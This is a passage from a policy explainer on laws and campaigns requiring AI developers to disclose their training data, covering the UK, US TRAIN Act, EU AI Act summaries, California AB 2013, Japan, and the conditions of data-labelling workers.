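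In its reply of 27 August, the government agreed that more transparency about training data can help rightsholders assert their rights, but it did not agree to the duty. It is reviewing best practice, including what information creators would find useful and what developers could reasonably provide, and will use the review to help decide whether to consider a duty like Phelan's. It also promised not to change copyright law unless it was confident that the changes would work and would support the creative industries, the AI sector and the wider economy. That test is hard to meet for any measure that one of those groups opposes. UK law still does not require developers to disclose which copyright works they used.

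British creators have a further difficulty, because developers train most foundation models abroad. In November 2025 the High Court ruled on a claim by the picture agency Getty Images against Stability AI, which had trained its image generator outside the UK. The court found that the model did not contain copies of Getty's works, so bringing it into the country did not infringe copyright. As of March 2026 the ruling was under appeal. If it stands, a British photographer could learn from a complete list of training data that a developer in California had used her pictures and still have no claim in Britain over the training. Many rightsholders therefore want the UK to follow the EU and set conditions for selling a model there, wherever it was trained.

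### A subpoena in the United States and a levy in India

A bill in the US Congress would let rightsholders ask developers directly instead of waiting for them to publish a list. Senator Peter Welch and three colleagues from both parties introduced the *Transparency and Responsibility for Artificial Intelligence Networks Act* (2025), or TRAIN Act, in July 2025. According to a summary from Welch's office, *Transparency and Responsibility for Artificial Intelligence Networks (TRAIN) Act of 2025* (2025), the bill is meant to help copyright owners find out whether developers used their works, so that they can enforce their rights.

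Under the bill, a copyright owner who believes in good faith that a developer trained on their work could request a subpoena, a legal order to produce documents, by taking a sworn declaration to the clerk of any federal district court. If the papers were in order, the clerk would have to issue the subpoena. The developer would have to hand over copies of the works, or records that identify them "with certainty". The owner could ask only about their own works, use the answer only to protect their rights, and not pass the material on without permission. A court could punish an owner who asked in bad faith.

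If the developer did not comply, courts would presume that it had copied the work unless it could prove otherwise. This would help copyright owners, because copying is the hardest fact for an outsider to prove. The developer could still argue that the copying was legal under fair use, the US rule that permits some copying without the owner's consent.

The bill does not require developers to keep records. A 2024 *Washington Post* investigation, cited by Buick, found that many AI companies kept no internal records of their training data for fear that someone would use them as evidence. The presumption would give companies a reason to keep them, though courts might have to decide whether a developer with no records had failed to comply. The bill also has no exemption for small developers, and it covers companies that substantially modify someone else's model by training it further. A start-up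 that adapted a model using a few thousand articles could receive a subpoena about them.

Representatives Madeleine Dean and Nathaniel Moran introduced a House version in January 2026. In August, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed both versions as "Introduced". They will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass one of them first.

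In December 2025, a committee set up by India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade published a working paper for comment. It proposed letting developers train on any work they had lawfully obtained, without asking permission, in return for royalties that a central body would collect and distribute. Developers would owe royalties even if creators could not prove that their particular works had been used. The central body would still need some idea of what developers had used in order to divide the money fairly, and creators who object to any use of their work would lose the right to stop it.

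### Whether developers could produce the list

Developers have practical objections to item-level disclosure, apart from their worries about lawsuits and trade secrets. The first stage of training a large model often uses billions of works, according to the UK government. No register lists them all, because copyright arises automatically when someone creates a work. The United States has a register, but authors own their copyright whether or not they register their work. Ownership can also be hard to work out, because a single news page may contain a reporter's text, an agency's photograph and a quoted song lyric, each with a different owner.

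Buick warns that checking even the title and author of every item would take a lot of work and could drive out smaller developers, leaving the market to the largest.

There are good reasons not to make developers identify every owner, but rightsholders don't need them to. If a developer published the web addresses it had collected, owners could search for their own pages. A program needs a page's address to download it, so saving the address takes almost no extra work. The list would be too long for a person to read easily, but a search engine could handle it much more easily.

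Web addresses would not help an owner find a pirated novel or a photograph that thousands of sites have copied. The owner could instead submit a copy, and the developer could search its data for a match, which requires neither a register nor accurate titles. Matching would produce some errors, especially with short extracts and edited pictures, and somebody would have to pay for it. The TRAIN Act, which relies on owners to come forward, would need a similar system to work on a large scale.

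Developers have a stronger case against disclosure rules for models they have already trained. If they did not record where the data came from, or deleted it afterwards, they cannot provide the information even if the law requires it. It would be reasonable to apply a strict duty only to future models, but that would not help creators who object to existing ones.

### Personal data and the right to object

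Training data also includes personal data, such as the names, forum posts and photographs of people who may never have used an AI product. People want to know whether a developer has their data so that they can object to its use or have it erased. In 2024 the Austrian privacy group noyb complained to the country's data protection authority on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. OpenAI had refused to correct or erase it, and noyb argued that the company could not tell people what data it held about them. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a research group, told the UK regulator that the full privacy risks are hard to assess because no one independent of the developers examines them in advance.

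In principle, privacy campaigners have a stronger legal position than creators. UK data protection law requires organisations to tell people how they use their personal data, and gives people the right, with exceptions, to see that data, object to its use and have it erased. Authors have no equivalent right to ask a developer how it has used their books.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, complained that in practice developers often ignored such requests or built systems that could not fulfil them, according to a summary of its conclusions in Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence*. Almond (2024), writing for the ICO in *Generative AI developers, it's time to tell people*, said the regulator had found "a serious lack of transparency", especially about training data.

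In 2025 the ICO began to supervise developers directly. *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) reports that it chose 11 based on the risk that they would break the rules, their share of the UK market and their use of riskier data. On 8 October 2026 the ICO announced that ten had changed their practices or promised to: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. It had paused this work with the eleventh, xAI, after opening a formal investigation into the company's Grok chatbot.

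The companies promised clearer information, better ways for people to use their rights, and tougher assessments of safeguards. Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course* reports, for example, that Anthropic has rewritten its privacy policy for people who do not use its products, to explain the different purposes for which it processes personal data while developing models. Apple will add details of its purposes, safety measures and filters to its privacy documents. The public can learn from these changes what a company does with personal data in general, but not whether it trained on a particular post or photograph, so a creator would consider this a low level of disclosure.

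On the same day, the ICO opened a call for evidence on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human oversight. The call ran until 20 November, and the ICO will use the answers to write guidance and a statutory code of practice. The ten companies' promises came from the earlier supervision, although some coverage presented them as a result of the call.

The ICO accepts that nobody has settled how people can get their details removed from a model already trained on them (Heaton, 2026, *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*). A developer can delete a post from its dataset, but training has by then adjusted the model's parameters in response to billions of items, and no single parameter holds the post. The model can still sometimes reproduce the text. The ICO noted growing evidence that outsiders can extract training data, which may include email signatures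 and passwords (Poireault, 2026, *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push*). It has raised the limits of the current law with the government.

Timing matters more for privacy than for copyright. A court can award an author money years after a developer copied her book, but someone who wants a medical history kept out of a model needs to know before training starts whether the developer will collect it. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, acknowledged in draft guidelines of 2026 that developers cannot always tell in advance whether web scraping will pick up sensitive data such as health records (Jameson, *Mind the gap*).

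Privacy campaigners also have less use for a public list. A list detailed enough to show that a developer had collected someone's post on a cancer forum would draw attention to the post. A private answer to that person, much like the one the TRAIN Act would give a copyright owner, would avoid that.

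## Training-data summaries in the European Union, California and Japan

British creators have so far failed to get a law requiring developers to disclose what they trained on, but the EU already has one. Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires the developer of every foundation model on the EU market to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used to train it. The requirement began as amendments in the European Parliament, after organisations of authors and other rightsholders complained that developers were training on their work.

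The Act does not define "sufficiently detailed". According to its introductory text, the summary should help people with a legitimate interest, including copyright holders, to enforce their rights. It also says that the EU should take account of trade secrets and that the summary should be "generally comprehensive" rather than technically detailed. The Act left the AI Office, part of the European Commission, to write a template that every developer must follow, so campaigners and companies spent the next year arguing about what the template should contain.

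### The proposal from Mozilla and Open Future

Warso, Gahntz and Keller (2024) published their own template in *Sufficiently detailed?*, more than a year before the official one appeared. Zuzanna Warso and Paul Keller work at Open Future, a European think tank, and Maximilian Gahntz works at the Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser.

The push for training-data summaries began with copyright. EU law lets developers copy works for automated analysis, which includes AI training, if they had lawful access to the work and the owner has not opted out. An owner can't check either condition without knowing what the developer collected.

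But Warso and colleagues argued that many other people have a legitimate interest in the same facts. People can't easily use their rights over their personal data if they don't know a developer holds it. Researchers can't repeat an experiment without good records of the data. A business that builds a recruitment tool on a foundation model could test the tool for bias more precisely if it knew which groups the data left out, and a rejected applicant might need the same information to bring a complaint. Small developers could find out where larger rivals get good data. Consumer and children's organisations could judge whether a product suited its users.

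These groups need different facts. Open Future's *Advancing Training Data Transparency in the EU AI Act* (2024) explains that publishers want to know which websites a developer scraped and how it handled opt-outs. People who use a company's email service want to know whether the company trained on their messages, and researchers who study why models make false statements want to know the dates and subjects of the data. The proposed template was long because it was meant to serve all of them.

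The proposal's most practical idea was a list of the largest websites in the data. *EU Training Data Transparency*, an article from Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, defended this idea with figures from FineWeb, a public dataset of web pages. The researcher who wrote the article had contributed to the proposal. FineWeb covers 4 million domains (website names such as example.com). The largest 100 hold 5 percent of its pages, the largest 1,000 hold 13 percent and the largest 10,000 hold 28 percent. A fairly short list therefore gives outsiders a good idea of what kind of text a model learned from, and the developer doesn't have to guess what they will ask.

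### The Commission's template

The European Commission published the official form in July 2025 in its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). It had received more than 430 responses to a consultation and further comments from 111 organisations and other participants. In the notice, the Commission accepts that the summary should serve privacy, research, non-discrimination, consumers and competition as well as copyright, a view similar to the proposal's.

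The first fields identify the developer, the model, the date it went on the EU market, any earlier model it was adapted from and the latest date of data collection. The remaining fields compare with the 2024 proposal as follows.

| Subject | The Commission's template | The 2024 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Total size | One of three ranges for each type of content | Number of works or tokens, number of datasets, size in gigabytes |
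| Kinds of content | General description; languages; regional or demographic features if the information is readily available | Proportions by language, region and other categories, and steps taken to make the data representative |
| Public datasets | Names and links for large ones; general description of the rest | Name, link, owner, language, purpose and share of the total for every dataset |
| Licensed data | Whether the developer has any licences from rightsholders, and for what type of content | The source, the licence and whether it is exclusive |
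| Other private datasets | Names only if publicly known; otherwise a general description | The source and the owner |
| Scraped websites | Names, purposes and behaviour of the crawlers; dates; kinds of site; the top 10 percent of domains | How the crawler chose pages; the top 5 percent or 100,000 domains for each type of content, with weights |
| User data | Whether the developer used prompts or data from its other products, and which products | Which products |
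| Synthetic data | Whether the developer trained on another model's output, and which model | How the developer generated it |
| Other sources | A description, for example of digitised books or data labelled by people | Details of any other source |
| Processing | How the developer respects opt-outs; how it removes illegal content | Opt-outs, legal basis, anonymisation, filtering, labelling and sampling |
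| Ethical review | Nothing | Whether one took place, who did it and the outcome |

A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3 percent of the public datasets used for that type of content.

The Commission dropped most of the numbers. For text, a developer ticks one of three boxes: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or over 10 trillion. Maynard, in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, combined the early summaries into a single dataset and found that the top range no longer distinguishes between models. It includes Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but also SmolLM3, a small open model from Hugging Face with 3 billion parameters.

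Disclosure about licensed data shrank even more. A developer ticks the same box whether it has licensed the archives of one newspaper or a hundred. The European Commission reasoned that rightsholders already know about the agreements because they signed them. A picture agency does know, but a photographer whose pictures the agency licensed may not. Start-ups also lose the information about exclusive contracts that the proposal would have given them.

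The questions about filtering, anonymisation and labelling mostly disappeared too. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* (2025) warned that researchers could not tell whether a developer had balanced its data between men and women, and that people would not learn whether it had removed their names from social media posts. On illegal content, a developer could simply write that it had used appropriate modern filters.

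The Commission improved on the proposal in places. Developers must name their crawlers, so that website owners can block them, and must say which commercially available models they used to generate synthetic data. Its 10 percent threshold for listing websites is also higher than the 5 percent the campaigners had suggested.

### Whether a small website would appear

A large developer must list the top 10 percent of the domains it scraped, ranked by how much content it took from each. Small and medium-sized companies must list the top 5 percent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The rule covers only sites that the developer scraped itself or paid someone to scrape. If a developer got an illustrator's drawing through Common Crawl, it must name Common Crawl but does not have to list the illustrator's site.

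MLex's *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reported uncertainty about the rule's scope. According to Open Future, one problem is that the proposal clearly required separate lists for text, images and video, while the template refers to a list that is representative "across all modalities where applicable". The Commission did not explain how a developer should compare a video with a page of text.

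Even the 10 percent figure can be read in two ways. The wording most naturally means a tenth of the domains by number, which for a collection like FineWeb would be 400,000. If a developer instead listed the largest domains until they made up a tenth of the content, it would list fewer than 1,000.

Suppose a large developer takes the natural reading, scrapes 4 million domains and lists 400,000 of them. The smallest site on the list supplied 500 megabytes. An illustrator's website has 300 drawings of about 300 kilobytes each, or 90 megabytes in all, so it is one of the 3.6 million scraped sites left off the list. If the developer ranks sites by number of words, hers ranks even lower, because it contains little text besides captions.

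Separate lists would help some artists. Suppose that 1 million of the domains supplied pictures, and that the smallest site in the top tenth of these supplied 1,000 pictures. An artist with 1,200 drawings of the same size, about 360 megabytes, would not appear on the combined list but would appear on the list of image sites. The illustrator with 300 drawings would appear on neither, nor would she appear on the list in the 2024 proposal, since its threshold was no lower.

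The template requires only the main part of a web address, so an illustrator whose portfolio is at jane.example.com would at best find example.com, the hosting company's domain, on the list.

For domains not on the list, the European Commission also recommends in the notice that developers tell rightsholders on request whether they scraped a particular site and trained on its content. An illustrator with her own website could find out this way, but developers are free to ignore the recommendation. The AI Office can check whether a developer has filled in the form correctly, but it will not investigate whether a particular work was in the training data.

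### The first five summaries

The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Developers of models on the market before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The AI Office could not penalise anyone until 2 August 2026.

In the first few months, the largest developers disclosed about as much as before. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) reproduced everything that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had published about the data for GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Mistral Large 3, which came to three short passages. OpenAI's was one sentence naming public information from the internet and information from partners, users, human trainers and researchers. All three companies had signed an EU code of practice that acknowledges the duty to publish a summary.

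Open Future suggested that each company was waiting for a rival to go first. It also suspected that the companies did not want to admit how similar their data was, since all of them had probably collected nearly everything publicly available. Nobody can confirm the similarity without the lists of websites.

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) published the first systematic study of the summaries, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*. Gahntz had also helped write the 2024 proposal, so the team was not neutral about how much developers should disclose. They searched the web, model repositories, companies' legal pages and technical reports. By January 2026 they had found four summaries, along with a document from Microsoft that resembled the template but did not mention the law. They found none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI.

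To grade the five documents, Blankvoort and colleagues broke the template down into 242 checks. The developer's name and its contact details, for example, were separate checks. Each answer earned 1 point if sufficient, half a point if partly sufficient and nothing if not, and the team weighted the points by importance. They then averaged the results into a transparency score, which combined clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness, and a usefulness score, which combined how easily readers could get at the information and how well they could understand it. One person scored each document and a second checked the result.

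| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) |
| Bielik v3 11B Instruct | SpeakLeash | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) |

Microsoft left whole sections out of its document. It answered a question about whether it had trained the model on public data by saying that it obeys the laws on personal information.

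The scores measure how well a developer completed the form, so a developer can score well while disclosing very little. Bria got an A for usefulness although it trained only on licensed data, about which the template requires almost nothing. Apertus's A+ does not mean that an illustrator could find out whether a particular drawing was in the data. The evaluators worked from the documents and could not compare them with the data.

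In a later article, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, Blankvoort and colleagues argued that well-funded companies could surely do what small teams of researchers and open-source developers had done. The argument is convincing for most of the form but less so for the list of websites. According to Maynard, the developers of Apertus and SmolLM3 reported that they had done no crawling of their own, so they had no list to compile.

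### The dispute of August 2026

The big companies began to publish as the date for enforcement approached. OpenAI's summary for GPT-5.5 is dated 29 July 2026, and its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) followed a day later. The AI Accountability Lab, the research group in Dublin where Blankvoort and Pandit work, had found 39 summaries by 7 August. Some of the increase since January reflects new models and more searching, but the timing suggests that companies responded more to the threat of fines than to the duty to publish.

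The new summaries were worse than most of the first five. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) gave most of them a C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness. None of the new summaries listed the websites its developer had scraped, although the template requires this. The illustrator in the example above would therefore not have found her site listed even if it had been one of the largest on the internet.

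Other gaps also mattered to rightsholders. Most developers named Common Crawl but not which edition they used, so a website owner could not tell which one to check. Mistral did not name its crawlers. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a method of filtering illegal content, which leaves open whether it did. The summaries were also hard to find. OpenAI, for example, put its summary on a general help page about the AI Act, separate from its model documentation.

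The AI Accountability Lab concluded that most developers were complying superficially to avoid real compliance. Its grades alone can't prove this, because its scoring treats optional fields as compulsory, so a developer could meet every legal requirement and still lose marks. The missing lists of websites are much stronger evidence.

The EU politics news outlet Euractiv reported the resulting dispute between the companies and the EU on 7 August. The companies had developed their position over the previous two years. In January, six months after the template came out, Google and OpenAI told Euractiv that they were still working out what the rules required. There was some real uncertainty, particularly about how to rank websites, but a developer can choose a ranking method and explain it. That uncertainty also does not explain why a company would leave out the names of its crawlers.

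Their other defence is trade secrecy. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, argued in 2024 that the exact content used to train a model was very sensitive and that trade secrets should be protected "at all costs". Open Future replied that a summary does not reveal the exact content. EU law protects information as a trade secret only if it is secret, it is valuable because it is secret, and its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret, so public web pages do not qualify.

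Even if every page on a list is public, the choice of pages can still be secret and valuable. Its value depends on whether all developers collect nearly the same material, as Open Future suspected. If they do, rivals would learn little from each other's lists; if not, a list could help a rival but would also tell rightsholders and researchers much more. The Commission already weighed trade secrets when it wrote the template, and cut the questions about licences, quantities and filtering partly for that reason. Trade secrecy is therefore a poor reason to leave a required field empty, though it justifies a short answer where the template allows one.

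Companies have a better answer to some complaints about missing summaries, which is that one summary can cover several models if its content would be the same for each. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) states that its information on the types and quantities of data applies to more than GPT-5.5. If one model is a modified version of another, the developer may not need to write a new summary from scratch.

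The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, had found the office very cooperative until then. The office also opened an online tool for complaints.

Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that more than 30 AI companies had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for technology, said the Commission had written to developers that had not published the form or had not answered its informal questions about copyright. A company that ignores such a request can receive a second one and then a fine. The fine for breaking the rules themselves can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million,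 whichever is higher.

By early December the number of summaries had doubled. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 and had graded 64 of them. It described the AI Office's investigation as still under way. ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent had joined MiniMax, the only Chinese developer with a summary in August. The largest companies' summaries had improved little. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 got a C and a D+. Pleias, a small developer that trains on openly licensed material, got an A+ for both.

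The AI Accountability Lab also listed 46 models that it thought needed a summary but for which it found none. They included Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash and OpenAI's video generator Sora 2. The list also included four of IBM's Granite models, although IBM had the highest score in the 2025 transparency index. The list is preliminary, and some of these models may share a summary with another model or have one that nobody has found. The EU has no central register where a rightsholder could check for one.

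### California's twelve topics

California has required a similar document since 1 January 2026, under a law called AB 2013. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, explains that developers must publish a high-level summary on their own websites covering:

1. the sources or owners of the datasets
2. how the data serves the purpose of the system
3. the number of data points, as a range if necessary
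4. the types of data
5. whether the data includes material protected by intellectual property rights or is entirely in the public domain
6. whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets
7. whether they contain personal information
8. whether they contain aggregate information about consumers
9. whether and why the developer cleaned or processed the data
10. when it collected the data, and whether collection continues
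11. when it first used the data
12. whether it used synthetic data

California's law covers systems released since January 2022, while the EU gave developers of older models until August 2027 to comply. It also applies to people and organisations that substantially modify a system, including by further training, and has no general exemption for small companies or open models. It exempts systems used only for security and integrity or only for flying aircraft, and national security or defence systems that only a federal body can use.

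California also asks for some facts that the EU does not. The first topic on its list is the sources or owners of the datasets, whereas an EU summary need not name anyone who licensed data to the developer. But California has no equivalent of the EU's list of websites or its requirement to name crawlers. It also has no template, so developers can decide how to organise their answers and how much detail to give.

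OpenAI disclosed very little. According to Popular AI, its California summary groups the data for all its systems into public material, data from partnerships, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and dates the start of collection to around 2018. The categories are much the same as those OpenAI had given for GPT-5, and they don't identify the partners. xAI's summary also uses broad categories, such as public internet data and third-party material.

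An illustrator who reads OpenAI's summary would learn that the company has been collecting public material for about eight years. If her drawings were online during that time, OpenAI may have collected them, but she can't learn anything more from the summary. It would be more useful to someone who wanted to know whether OpenAI trains on information from its users, because it states that the company does.

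AB 2013 does not set its own penalties. According to an analysis for a state legislative committee, California was expected to enforce it through its general unfair competition law, and the state's justice department has asked for money to do so. The duty remains in force while xAI challenges the law in court. The law's effect depends largely on how officials interpret "high-level", since a summary as broad as OpenAI's touches on many of the twelve topics but gives outsiders little to check.

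### Japan's guiding principles

Japan's government has urged AI companies to disclose their training data, but without the EU's fines. The Japan Times' *Government urges AI firms to disclose learning data* (2026) reported in August on new guiding principles for companies that provide AI systems and services in the country, including those based overseas. Such principles are not normally binding, though a foreign developer that declines would risk criticism and perhaps a stricter law later. The largest developers left the EU's template unanswered for most of a year when it was already law but carried no immediate penalty, so Japan's request is unlikely to lead them to disclose more than they already publish elsewhere.

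## Data workers and environmental groups on labour, energy and water

Data workers know what is in part of the training data because they wrote, labelled or filtered it. Many of them don't know which developer they did this for, what it will use their work to build, or how much it paid. Climate groups and people who live near data centres want to know how much electricity and water developers use. Developers disclose little about either subject. Bommasani and colleagues found in 2023 that the average company satisfied 17 percent of the indicators on data labour and the same share of those on compute, which included energy use and carbon emissions. Only the indicators on models' effects on society had a lower average.

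### From developer to data worker

Developers buy much of this work through contractors. Some, such as Sama and TELUS Digital, are outsourcing companies that employ people or hire them on contract to work for a client. Others, such as Scale AI and Clickworker, run crowdwork platforms, where freelancers take tasks online and may earn nothing if the client rejects the result. Some work passes through more than one contractor. For example, some of the people who rate answers from Google's Gemini models work for staffing firms such as Cynet and Digitive, which supply workers to GlobalLogic, a Hitachi group company that in turn supplies Google.

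In *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, Silva traced such chains for SOMO, a Dutch research organisation, using media reports, union statements and company publications. She found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia used at least 30 contractors between them, and that Amazon alone appeared to use 18. The true numbers are probably higher, because Amazon, Google and Meta refused in 2025 to say which contractors they used.

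Developers have a commercial reason for secrecy, because the instructions they give data workers can reveal what they want their next model to do. When Meta agreed in June 2025 to buy 49 percent of Scale AI, Google cut ties with Scale, reportedly to keep Meta from learning about Google's plans.

Developers also have a legal reason to keep their distance from data workers. After content moderators in Nairobi sued Meta, the company argued that a Kenyan court could not hear the case because it was not based in Kenya and did not trade there. The court disagreed in February 2023 (Musau, 2023, *Kenyan moderators behind ChatGPT want parliament to probe OpenAI, Sama over exploitation*). Kenya's Senate later passed a bill that would limit such lawsuits, and tech workers challenged it in the High Court (Nderi, 2025, *Kenya*). Joan Kinyua, president of Kenya's Data Labelers Association, told the AI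 Now Institute in early 2026 that the bill had become law and that workers could now sue only the outsourcing company. In December, Fairwork (2025), a research project that rates employers, had described the bill as still before Parliament and as limiting the outsourcing companies' own liability. If Kinyua is right, a Kenyan worker who learns the developer's name can no longer sue the developer, but she can still use the name in negotiations and in the press.

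Knowing the developer's name matters in negotiations because the developer's decisions largely determine what a contractor can afford to pay. In 2023, US workers on a Google project at Appen, another contractor, won a raise from as little as $10 an hour to at least $14. Google, which accounted for about 30 percent of Appen's revenue, ended the contract in 2024, saying it wanted to improve efficiency. Workers who can bargain only with a company like Appen face the risk that it will lose the work if its prices rise.

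### Early demands from Kenya and the US Congress

Richard Mathenge and three colleagues filed the Kenyan petition of July 2023 on behalf of people who had worked for Sama on ChatGPT. They complained partly about disclosure, saying their contracts had not described the violent material they would have to read. If the contracts had described it, they could have turned the job down or asked beforehand what support they would get. They said they had received no psychological support and now suffered from post-traumatic stress disorder, depression and other illnesses.

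Sama denied that it had offered too little support (Privacy International's *Kenyan content moderators sue over working conditions*). It also said it had left content moderation in March 2023 and no longer worked with OpenAI (The Standard's *Parliament told to investigate AI firm working conditions*). OpenAI acknowledged that the work had been challenging (ITWeb Africa's *OpenAI responds to Kenya’s ‘toxic work’ petition*).

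As well as establishing the facts, the petitioners wanted Parliament to withdraw the licences of companies that exploited workers, regulate the outsourcing of dangerous technology work, and recognise harmful content as an occupational hazard. An investigation would have given Parliament evidence for these measures.

Two months later, eight members of the US Congress led by Senator Ed Markey and Representative Pramila Jayapal sent nine companies a much more detailed list of questions, which the Office of Senator Markey (2023) published. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Scale AI. The members asked each company:

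- how many data workers it had used each year since 2020, and how many were employees, contractors or pieceworkers
- which contractors and platforms supplied them, and in which countries they worked
- what hourly rates it required, and how it worked out a fair price for a task
- how much money workers had forfeited when it suspended their accounts
- whether workers who handled traumatic material got mental health care
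- whether it recorded their keystrokes or took pictures of them at work

They defined "your company" to include its contractors, subcontractors and the platforms it worked with. Otherwise a developer could truthfully answer that it employed no data workers. Wan and colleagues note that several companies in the 2024 index said they used no human labour to create training data. Readers can't judge such an answer without knowing whether it covers contractors.

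The members wanted the answers so that they could understand working conditions and consumers could make informed choices about AI products. They also pointed out that rushed or badly trained workers could let dangerous outputs through or introduce bias, so even customers who didn't care about labour rights would have a reason to ask.

The companies had until 11 October 2023 to reply, but the letter set no penalty for an incomplete answer. Later that month, a group of workers and civil society organisations wrote to the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, complaining that the companies had not answered adequately. TechEquity (2023), which campaigns on work in the technology industry, published their letter.

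The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include technology companies and campaign groups, has argued that work on AI transparency largely leaves out workers. It wants companies to disclose information about workers, give information to workers, and let workers help decide what to disclose. A developer could publish its average pay rates without telling a labeller in Nairobi what her next task will be. The partnership's 2022 sourcing guidelines cover more immediate needs, such as a living wage, clear instructions and someone to contact about problems. In 2024 the partnership added a template for companies to publish how they treat data workers.

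### What workers asked for in 2025 and 2026

In September 2025 the US union CWA, its affiliate for Google workers, and TechEquity published *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. The report called for contractors to tell data workers how long a project would last, whether it could lead to a permanent job, and how much the client paid for their time. Suppose a data worker earns $15 an hour. If she knew that the developer paid the contractor $40 for that hour, she could argue that the contractor had room to pay her more. If the developer paid only $18, she would know to press the developer instead.

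The Alphabet Workers Union (2025) surveyed 160 US data workers and conducted 15 interviews. Seventy percent said their employers had asked them to sign a consent form for sensitive content, and 62 percent said their employer offered no mental health support. Most could refuse such content or move to another project, but 11 percent said they would lose their jobs if they did not sign. Disclosure alone is of little use to those workers, because they know what the work involves and can't afford to refuse it. A small survey by a union that is trying to recruit data workers can't establish how common the problem is, but it shows that the problem isn't confined to poorer countries.

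The union also wanted workers to be able to speak about their concerns without breaking non-disclosure agreements. This would take developers less effort than most forms of disclosure, since workers already have much of the information and the developer would not need to publish anything. Developers could still reasonably forbid workers to reveal a model's unreleased features, but they seem to have much less reason to keep pay, hours or exposure to violent material secret.

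Kinyua wants data workers to know whom they are working for and what technology they are helping build. She also uses developers' names in campaigns, and says public criticism has worked where laws have not, because the companies dislike bad publicity for their products. Silva called on the big technology companies to disclose which contractors they use and on what terms, so that outsiders could check them. Amazon and OpenAI say they have rules for how their suppliers treat workers, but outsiders cannot tell whether suppliers follow those rules without knowing who the suppliers are.

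Other groups have put protecting workers ahead of disclosure. In June 2025 an alliance of content moderators' unions called on TikTok, Meta, Alphabet and OpenAI to protect moderators' mental health throughout their supply chains (UNI Global Union's *Global content moderators alliance demands Mental Health Protocols in Tech supply chain* (2025)). Its first proposal was a strict limit on the time each moderator spends looking at harmful material. The alliance had surveyed 206 moderators, and 81 percent said their employer needed to do more for their mental health (UNI Global Union's *The People Behind the Screens*). Kinyua's association wants a code of conduct that would include an employment contract with fair pay, breaks and psychological support (AFP (2025)).

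So far, data workers have mostly obtained better terms from individual contractors. The Kenyan association is drafting its code with government ministries, and says that one contractor, CloudFactory, is willing to offer longer contracts and better pay (WageIndicator's *Data Labelers Association speaks up for invisible workers*). Workers have set up works councils at several contractors in Germany. But GlobalLogic dismissed workers on Google's Gemini project in 2025 after they complained about pay and conditions, according to media reports cited by Silva. In January 2026, workers at Covalen in Dublin, who do AI training for Meta, were still striking for union recognition.

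The largest formal gain is an international treaty on work through digital platforms, which the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour, adopted on 12 June 2026 (Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026)). The vote was 406 to 8, with 36 abstentions (Co-op News' *International Labour Conference adopts first convention on decent work*). The treaty covers data work as well as delivery and taxi driving (Digital Watch's *ILO adopts Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention 2026*). It includes binding principles on pay transparency, but countries must ratify it and write it into their own law (Garcia's *ILO adopts a convention setting standards for the gig economy* (2026)). Pay transparency could help a freelancer check how a platform calculated her earnings, but that is different from the right to know the client, which Kinyua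 wants.

A California bill, AB 2653, would extend the state's code against buying from sweatshops to the data work behind AI systems. It had passed two committees by 22 April 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *California AB 2653 Sweatfree AI Code 2026*. Such a rule would give developers who want state contracts a reason to find out how data workers in their supply chains are treated.

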